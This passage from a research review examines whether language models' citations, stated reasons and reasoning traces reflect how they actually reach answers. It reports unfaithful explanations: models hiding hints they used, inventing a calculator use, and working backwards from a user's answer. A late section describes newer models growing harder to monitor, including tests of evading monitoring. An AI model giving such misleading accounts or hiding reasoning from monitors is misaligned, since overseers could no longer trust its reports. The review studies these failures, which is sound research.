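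Their detector adds up the knowledge scores of selected MLPs and subtracts the context scores of selected attention heads, with a weight for each group. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71, so the advantage was small.

Despite their names, the context and knowledge scores don't reliably show whether a word came from a document or from the model's memory. If the model recalls "Kampala" while a document also contains "Kampala", the context score can be high even though the document contributed nothing. The knowledge score registers any change that an MLP makes to the prediction, including changes based on information that attention has just brought in from a document. Sun and colleagues themselves call the scores "intuitive proxies". In their experiments,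 adding noise to the attention heads and strengthening the MLPs each disrupted sound answers more than the same changes to other components did. This is evidence that the components matter, but not that the scores are accurate.

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed the same kind of scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about financial reports. In Llama-2-7B, the heads whose context scores best separated sound answers from hallucinated ones tended to be those that copy text from one position to another. *InterpDetect* found no such link in Qwen3-0.6B, so this part of the explanation may not apply across model families.

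They then used Qwen's scores to check answers that GPT-4.1 mini had written. The detector's F1 was 75.4, a good result for a small detector and close to the 76.9 that GPT-5 achieved by reading the answers and documents. Because a different model wrote the answers, Qwen's activations cannot show how they were produced, and must instead reflect how well the document supports the text. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a weaker result, in which the knowledge signal from a 13-billion-parameter model seemed less informative for text that other models had written. It also notes that the memory needed to store the attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, which is a serious problem when the prompt contains many documents.

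### FACTUM and the citation token

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, applied this approach to citations. Their detector examines the digit in a marker such as "[Source: 1]" and tries to predict whether document 1 supports the sentence. It uses four scores:

- The contextual alignment score (CAS) is the cosine similarity between the vector at the digit and an average of the document tokens' vectors, weighted by attention.
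- The beginning-of-sentence attention score (BAS) is the share of attention that a head gives to the very first token of the input. Models often direct spare attention there, and Dassen and colleagues think this helps them to combine information over long texts.
- The parametric force score (PFS) is the length of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream.
- The pathway alignment score (PAS) is the cosine similarity between what the attention heads add in a layer and what the MLP adds. It is near 1 if the two reinforce each other, near 0 if they are unrelated and near −1 if they cancel out.

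The last two avoid the logit lens, which Dassen and colleagues consider unreliable. Dassen and colleagues also object that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, including the instructions, although Sun and colleagues define it over the retrieved text alone.

They tested two Llama models on long reports, each based on up to 15 news documents. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each cited document supported its sentence, and it agreed fairly well with human assessors on a sample of 100. This gave 301 citations for the smaller model, 93 of them unsupported, and 572 for the larger one, 107 of them unsupported. These are the AUROCs with logistic regression, the classifier that worked best for FACTUM:

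| Signals | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| FACTUM, all four scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| CAS and PFS only | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| ReDeEP-type scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |

Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods, from 0.536 to 0.737. But the ReDeEP-type scores reached 0.613 with a different classifier, which reduces the improvement to about 20%. For the larger model, perplexity was a stronger baseline than the ReDeEP-type scores with either classifier. Perplexity is a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own output.

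At its chosen cut-off, FACTUM caught 69% of the larger model's unsupported citations, and 33% of its warnings were right. By Abbas and colleagues' formula, such warnings are worth showing only if missing a bad citation is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. A tool could instead have a second model read the cited document, as Dassen and colleagues did to obtain their labels. FACTUM predicts the result of a check that anyone with the document can make, so it would be useful mainly where that check is too slow or expensive.

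FACTUM's labels also concern correctness only. A post-rationalised citation to a supporting document counts as correct, so a perfect FACTUM would let it through.

### How the signals change with model size

In the 3-billion-parameter model, all four scores were higher for correct citations. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as reading and recall reinforcing each other, with the model using its stored knowledge to corroborate what it has read. The high parametric force is surprising because ReDeEP associates strong MLP activity with errors. However, the two studies measured different quantities at different tokens. MLPs also do more than recall facts, so a large MLP update at the digit "1" need not contain any knowledge about the claim.

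In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention to the first token and parametric force were again higher for correct citations, but the results for the other two scores now depended on the classifier. Contextual alignment was higher, lower or no different, while pathway alignment was lower with logistic regression and higher with the other two. Dassen and colleagues favour the result from logistic regression, their most accurate detector, and conclude that in larger models the two pathways specialise and contribute separate information.

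Two models and one classifier out of three are weak evidence for this inference. The detector for the larger model used only the most predictive quarter of the components, while the one for the smaller model used them all. The classifiers also took summaries of the scores as inputs, which could be an average or a trend across layers, so a "lower" alignment may not mean that the pathways agreed less overall. The result is still a good reason to retest such detectors on every new model, because a signal that marks correct citations in one model may be useless or reversed in another.

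### Recall and truth

A detector trained to recognise errors may instead detect something that usually accompanies them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states (the activations in the residual stream) mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and carry little information about whether the result is true.

Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". It can also use it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, and they call this an associated hallucination. If the model has learned nothing about a person, it may produce a city that has no connection with the name, which they call an unassociated hallucination.

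To tell the two kinds of error apart, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's prediction shifted. They classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B's 12,293 completions included 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Probes on Llama's internal states separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the labels, because the researchers defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in activations that the researchers had not used for labelling, such as the strength of the vectors at the person's name. Training the model to decline also worked much better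 on unassociated errors, with the model refusing 82% of new cases, compared with 33% for associated errors.

Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 1% of answers about the least popular group and 14% of answers about the most popular. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects could therefore look reliable but miss many of the errors users encounter.

Cheang and colleagues used short completions without documents, so their figures do not apply directly to FACTUM or ReDeEP, but the same confusion could affect both. A model that strongly recalls a wrong fact about a famous person may show the same signs of recall as one that remembers correctly, and a high parametric force score would look reassuring in either case. Comparing the claim with the document can expose the error if the document gives the right fact.

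A reader who wants to know where an answer came from needs something closer to a signal of recall than a signal of truth. Brink and colleagues trained probes to detect the source of an answer directly. They also compared the source the probe detected with the source that could supply the answer. The risk of error rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage although it knew the answer, and by about 30% when it relied on memory although only the passage contained the answer. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source. A perfect detector of sources would thus flag a true statement the model had remembered and pass a false one it had copied from a document.

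## Behavioural tests of the reasons models state

The experiments on citations check whether a model correctly names the source of an answer. Researchers test other stated reasons in much the same way. They change something in the prompt, see what happens to the answer and compare that with the reasons the model gave. This requires only the model's text, so it also works on closed commercial models.

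### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

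If a hint changed the model's answer but the explanation does not mention the hint, the explanation omits a cause. A post-rationalised citation makes the opposite error by crediting a document that did not influence the answer. The hint test cannot detect this second error, and a model that mentions the hint may still be wrong about its other reasons.

In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as the professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. With others, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide for itself whether to use the answer. When the models had used a hint, Claude mentioned it in 25% of its traces and R1 in 39%.

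The impropriety of a hint doesn't consistently explain why models leave it out. R1 mentioned the group of hints that included unauthorised access less often than its average, at 19%, but Claude mentioned it more often than its average, at 41%. A preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions either, since the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

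Anthropic illustrates the problem with a question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. A hint wrongly marks fish as the correct answer. The model writes a long argument for that answer and never mentions the hint. The argument may have influenced the model's choice after the hint pointed it towards fish, but a reader of the reasoning trace would not know that the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint.

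Anthropic also tried to make Claude mention hints more often by training it on hard maths and coding problems, where it would have more use for its reasoning trace. The rate of mentions at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU (broad exam questions) and 41% on GPQA (difficult science questions), then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. This is still a better result than Khan and Bhuyan found for citations, which similar training did not significantly improve.

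In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces. The reward was for the answer, so the model had no incentive to report that it had used the hint.

Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are unlike ordinary use, as Anthropic acknowledges. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write out its real reasoning to reach the answer.

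Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the hint test has become much less useful for newer models. In a summary of the study, they report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the hints and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

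Ignoring a hint is an improvement, but it does not make a model's explanations more faithful. The test uses only answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 5 of 1,000 answers, researchers can examine only those 5 explanations, and they learn nothing about the reasons the model gives for the other 995 answers.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An explanation that reports how the model decides should improve those predictions. This method does not depend on misleading the model.

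In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, reads about a slightly different patient and guesses how the first model will answer. It makes one guess knowing only the first model's original answer and another after also reading the explanation. The first model then answers the new question, and the researchers compare its answer with both guesses. Over many questions, they calculate:

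*normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. The normalised gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. If accuracy had fallen to 76%, the gain would have been −0.20, and the explanations would have been misleading on the whole. Dividing by the room for improvement matters because the two patients are so similar that the predictor will often be right if it guesses the same answer again.

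The researchers used seven public datasets, including medical records, census data on income and the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers. For the related question, they picked another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models made predictions using explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

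Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

Some individual failures were bad, which the average does not show. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Gender decided the outcome, but the explanation did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way. The result resembles a failed hint test, although the researchers had not planted a hint.

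This example isn't typical of the failures. On the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five predictors when the person's education changed as when it did not, and about 1.25 times as likely for occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features, and are not generally hiding a social bias.

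### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than another model's would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the substitutes came from a stronger model. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

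The result is good evidence that self-explanations contain information specific to the model, but weaker evidence that the model got that information by examining its own decision. The same training shaped both its answers and its explanations. A model that has learned to treat old age as a major risk will tend to diagnose older patients with heart disease and to cite age when asked for a reason, even if its explanation uses nothing from the computation that produced the diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues accept a similar possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

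An explanation can predict behaviour while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease only from whether exercise brings on chest pain, but says it relied on the patient's age. If older patients in the data have this pain more often, both features will sometimes change together from one patient to the next. Someone using the explanation to predict the model's diagnosis then guesses correctly from the age, although the model responded to the pain. Changing only the age would expose the mistake, because the diagnosis would stay the same. Mayne and colleagues correctly object that tests that change one feature at a time miss interactions between features, but allowing two changes makes it harder to tell apart features that tend to occur together.

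Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation about age could work fairly well for a hospital that only wants to predict the model's next diagnosis, but a developer who removed age from the records to correct the model would not change its diagnoses.

Researchers could apply the same measure to citations by testing whether a citation helps someone predict if the answer would change when the document is revised. The larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested with false dates would probably score poorly, because a citation on a claim was almost no help in predicting whether the model would follow a changed date.

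### Whether larger models explain themselves better

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. In the simulatability study, the normalised gain rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family. The commercial models showed no clear trend, and stronger reasoning settings brought little improvement. Mayne and colleagues cite Siegel and colleagues (2025) as finding that faithfulness improves with size, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) as finding a mixed pattern, and Matton and colleagues (2025) as finding that it gets worse.

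The share of explanations that misled all five predictors shows the same unevenness:

| Family | Smaller or lighter model | Larger or stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (GPT-5 nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

Very small models clearly do worse. Among larger models, Claude improved with size, Gemini got worse, and the difference for GPT-5 was within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 3 Flash were also among the five predictors, which may have lowered their own figures a little if models predict themselves better than they predict others.

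Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering once models reach a modest level of ability. This fits their data and could explain some of the disagreement between studies that tested different ranges of models. The studies also used different measures. A larger model could describe its criteria better in general but still fail to mention a particular influence, so it could score higher on simulatability without improving on a hint test.

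### Reports that change with the wording

Models also describe their own states, for instance by writing that they are uncertain or stuck. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports change when only the wording of the model's context changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message, and nobody told them the task was impossible.

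With every action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant that state was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the main runs, it could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying the reset was complete. In the other half, the model instead had a tool that reported the system was working normally.

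After using the reset tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3, although the task was as impossible as before. The table gives the average change right after each tool and the rise in ratings over a whole session, from the first ten actions to those after the fortieth:

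| Model | Change after reset tool | Change after neutral tool | Rise over session, reset tool | Rise over session, neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | 1.26 | 2.78 |

The immediate drops may exaggerate the effect. The models chose when to use the tools, and the reset tool's description had an instruction to use it when they noticed elevated strain. Unusually high ratings tend to fall at the next measurement anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool. But that tool's description had no such instruction, so they had less reason to use it when strain was high. This could also help explain why the tool's description had more effect than the message it returned. The session figures are better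 evidence, because Szeider decided which tool each run had. In those figures, the ratings rose less with the reset tool for all four models, though only slightly for Gemini.

Szeider gives two interpretations. The models' internal states may not have changed, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed the models' processing, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the models may have reported that change accurately. It is impossible to tell which is right from the models' outputs alone, because the ratings would be the same in either case.

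The main experiment asked models about their "processing state", and under the second interpretation a lower rating would be a fair answer, even though the state of the task had not changed. In a follow-up experiment, the models were told to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after they used the tool. Claude never used it under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. Gemini's and Grok's ratings were therefore poor reports of whether their submissions were succeeding, whatever was happening inside the models.

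The prompt required these ratings, which concerned the model's state rather than its reasons for an answer, so they provide little direct evidence about citations. They matter more to a developer who wants an AI agent to report when it is stuck or unsure, because the description of an unrelated tool could change the report.

### Objections to tests that change the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter a model's input are unsuitable for self-explanations. The first of their several reasons is that a model can change both its answer and its explanation even when the prompt stays the same, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the altered input caused the change.

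Researchers can allow for randomness in a model's answers by measuring how often they change without any edit. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option when a researcher adds a hint, and 5 of 100 switch to it when the researcher asks the same question again without the hint. About 25 of the 30 switches are then due to the hint. If 6 explanations mention the hint, that is 20% of all the switches, or 24% of those the hint caused. Randomness on this scale could not make the rate look this low if explanations usually mentioned the hint.

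This objection applies more strongly to the simulatability study, because each model answered each question only once. If a model is nearly undecided about a patient, its answer may change by chance, which no explanation could help the predictor foresee. Even a perfect explanation would then have a normalised gain below 1.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that models are sensitive to trivial features of a prompt. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a researcher who edits a patient's age may be seeing the effect of the changed wording rather than the changed age. Researchers can control for this by comparing the edit with a neutral one of the same kind, as Szeider did with the second tool. But if a comma did determine the answer, an explanation based entirely on the patient's symptoms left out a cause, and a good test should count that against the explanation.

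Their objection to deleting parts of the input is harder to answer. A model may still predict a text's sentiment after a researcher removes every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues say the model is then relying on its internal knowledge, which makes the test unreliable. They also accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation if the explanation attributed the answer to the deleted words. Neither conclusion is safe, because the model may have started using that knowledge only after the deletion, as in the Berlin example. Hint tests largely avoid this problem because they add information that the model could not have used before.

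Finally, edited text can look unnatural, and a model may refuse to answer or may respond to the oddity. Qwen2.5-14B did something like this when it objected to the false dates in Abbas and colleagues' passages. Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by using real records. An earlier method of generating edits produced medically inconsistent patients when they tried it on their breast cancer data. Using real records works well for tables of patients or employees, but few of the questions people ask a search tool have thousands of real near-duplicates.

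Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on tests of faithfulness. The objections are good reasons to add controls to these tests, and most of the studies they cast doubt on could be repeated with better controls.

### What the newest models write in their reasoning traces

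In late 2026 the companies with the most advanced models reported that reasoning traces were becoming less informative. They are concerned about monitorability, or how well an observer can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there.

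Much of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated the causes of such changes. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without a reasoning trace and how well they can control a trace's contents. Models that were better at predicting text after initial training were better at reasoning without a trace, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder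 to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

Anthropic has seen a similar change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

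These findings weaken the hope Anthropic raised in 2025 that models would have to write down their real reasoning to solve hard tasks. A model has to do this only when it cannot solve the task otherwise, and fewer tasks meet that condition as models solve more problems without written reasoning.

A trace that contains less can be just as faithful. A model that works out an answer internally could still describe its reasons accurately afterwards, and a brief explanation might predict its other answers well. But the trace would no longer record steps the model needed to reach the answer, so an observer would have less reason to trust it without other evidence. Lindsey gives the decline in monitorability as a reason to inspect models' activations directly, and OpenAI also calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

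## Stated reasons compared with internal traces

A model computes its explanation of an answer separately from the answer itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this second computation may not use whatever produced the answer, because the model could build a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Several groups have therefore traced how a model reached an answer and compared the trace with the reasons the model gave.

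### Attribution graphs

Some of the most detailed traces come from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model used to produce one token of its output.

A diagram of the model's own neurons would be hard to read, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers instead train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features. These are units that are rarely active and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each layer *ℓ*, the network computes:

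*feature activations at ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at ℓ)*

*estimated MLP output at ℓ = sum over layers k up to ℓ of (decoder weights from k to ℓ × feature activations at k)*

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty for active features, which keeps only about a hundred features active at each token. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had up to 30 million features.

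Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reproduce and fix the attention weights at their original values. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, although the two models may still compute it in different ways.

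Fixing the attention weights also makes the links between features easy to compute:

*strength of the link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t*

The total input to a feature is the sum of the links into it. Because a short prompt can produce millions of links, a program removes the features and links that matter least to the output. The researchers then read texts that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and group similar features by hand.

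The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model wrote "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut at the same time.

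Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so the examples can show that something happens in a model but not how often it happens.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. According to its attribution graph, it gets there by combining an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit:

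1. One path works with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Another path works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results together pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

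Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of some of the features. When they reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would have made it 92. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any exact account of the digits.

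Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph contains no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that produced quite different methods.

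The explanation is partly right. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, and the steps it lists are a valid way to check the answer. But the explanation leaves out the estimate, and the carrying it describes appears to be invented. An incomplete graph could have missed a carrying step, though some independent evidence suggests that such steps are hard to find. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for a separate "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The search seemed to succeed on test examples that always changed the carry and the tens digit of the answer together, but it failed completely on random examples.

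The addition example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a convincing but inaccurate account of how it computed that answer. It covers one model and one kind of task, and it does not measure how common such accounts are. The model answered in one word and gave its explanation in a later turn, so the example does not show that a reasoning trace written before the answer would be equally inaccurate. Because the researchers traced the number 95 but not the words of the explanation, it is unknown whether the explanation drew on any of the features that produced the answer.

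A citation identifies a source but doesn't describe how the model computed its answer, so it can't be wrong about that computation. Even a perfectly faithful citation therefore wouldn't show how the model combined the facts in a document.

### Traces that match, invent or work backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three reasoning traces that the same model wrote before its final answer. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The graph showed that it had found this answer by taking the square root of 64, as the trace would suggest.

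In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no evidence of a calculation, and the researchers think the model guessed. They accept that it may have done some computation that their method missed, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

The third problem asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5, but the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and also reached 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a calculation.

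Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this account. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem, the trace consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same in the square root problem, the model still computed the root correctly and gave the right answer.

This last test needs only the model's text, and it is enough to show that the hint controlled the cosine trace. The graph adds that the hint did so through division. In these examples, the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. Finding an unsuspected cause would be a harder and more useful test of the graph, because a behavioural test requires someone to think of the right change to make. The graph also does not explain why the model attended to the hint, since the method takes the attention weights as given.

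The model's explanation was more faithful in a medical example from the same study, where it named a concept that had helped to cause its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, which the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's preferred question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system.

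In another case, a man was tired and breathless and had swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain and wrote a rationale about several heart conditions. The graph did not clearly show whether the model had compared these conditions before choosing the question.

Each graph takes skilled labour, which limits how many explanations researchers can check this way. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describe automated versions that build graphs for individual steps of a trace.

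### NeuroFaith

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, give up much of this detail in order to score thousands of explanations. Their method has three steps:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and lists the concepts that it presents as reasons for the answer.
2. An interpretability method tests whether each concept is present in the hidden states of the model that gave the answer, or whether it influenced that answer.
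3. The score is the share of concepts that pass.

If the explanation contains *p* concepts and *I(c)* is the result of the test for concept *c*, then:

*faithfulness = (number of concepts with I(c) > 0) / p*

They first applied this to questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The director is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. An explanation should name the intermediate answer, in this case Bergman, so there is only one concept to test and the score is 0 or 1. Qwen3-32B extracted these intermediate answers with 99.5% accuracy when the researchers checked it on complete chains of facts.

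They looked for Bergman inside the model with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another run of a language model and has that run describe the contents in words. They took hidden states from several layers at the last token of the film's title, where earlier research had found that models work out the middle term. If any description included the name in the explanation, they counted the explanation as faithful.

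The table gives the results on Wikidata-2-hop, a set of such questions. The third and fourth columns cover correct answers only.

| Model | Correct answers | Explanation names the right middle term | Right middle term found in hidden states | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
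| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Explanations of correct answers were more often faithful than explanations of wrong ones, except in the smallest model. For correct answers, all four models on average named the right person more often than the method found that person in their hidden states. One reason could be that the model went directly from *Persona* to Sweden, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly did from Dallas to Austin, and worked out the director only when it had to explain its answer. Bhan and colleagues also conclude that models sometimes find the right middle term internally but fail to mention it, which may happen in some cases despite these averages.

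For questions with a fixed set of labels, the researchers used a more demanding test. They represented a concept as the average hidden state for texts that contain it minus the average for texts that do not. They then subtracted this vector from the model's hidden states with increasing strength *λ* and fitted a line:

*probability of the model's answer = β₀ + β₁ × λ*

The researchers use the slope *β₁* as the concept's importance and set it to zero if it is not statistically significant. The scoring rule as printed counts concepts with a positive slope, meaning those whose removal makes the answer more likely. The researchers presumably reverse the sign in practice.

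On news articles, faithfulness for correct answers ranged from 54.6% for Gemma-2-2B to 96.0% for Gemma-2-9B, with the larger Gemma-2-27B at 74.0%. On legal documents, it ranged from 53.0% for Gemma-2-27B to 94.8% for Mistral-7B. Faithfulness therefore did not rise consistently with model size.

Bhan and colleagues next looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Probes based on such directions reached F1 scores of 61% to 75%. In the two-step task, pushing the activations along the direction turned 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. The evidence for a general representation of faithfulness is weaker. In Gemma-2-27B, the directions for news and legal documents were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.49, but the directions for legal documents and two-step questions were partly opposed, with a similarity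 of −0.37.

### If the reading of the hidden states is wrong

NeuroFaith's score for the two-step questions depends on Patchscopes describing the hidden states correctly. If the model used Bergman but none of the descriptions mentions him, a faithful explanation scores 0. The opposite error is also possible. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override what a hidden state contains, so a description might include "Ingmar Bergman" merely because his name often appears with *Persona*. An unfaithful explanation would then score 1.

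The effect on the overall rate depends on how common each error is:

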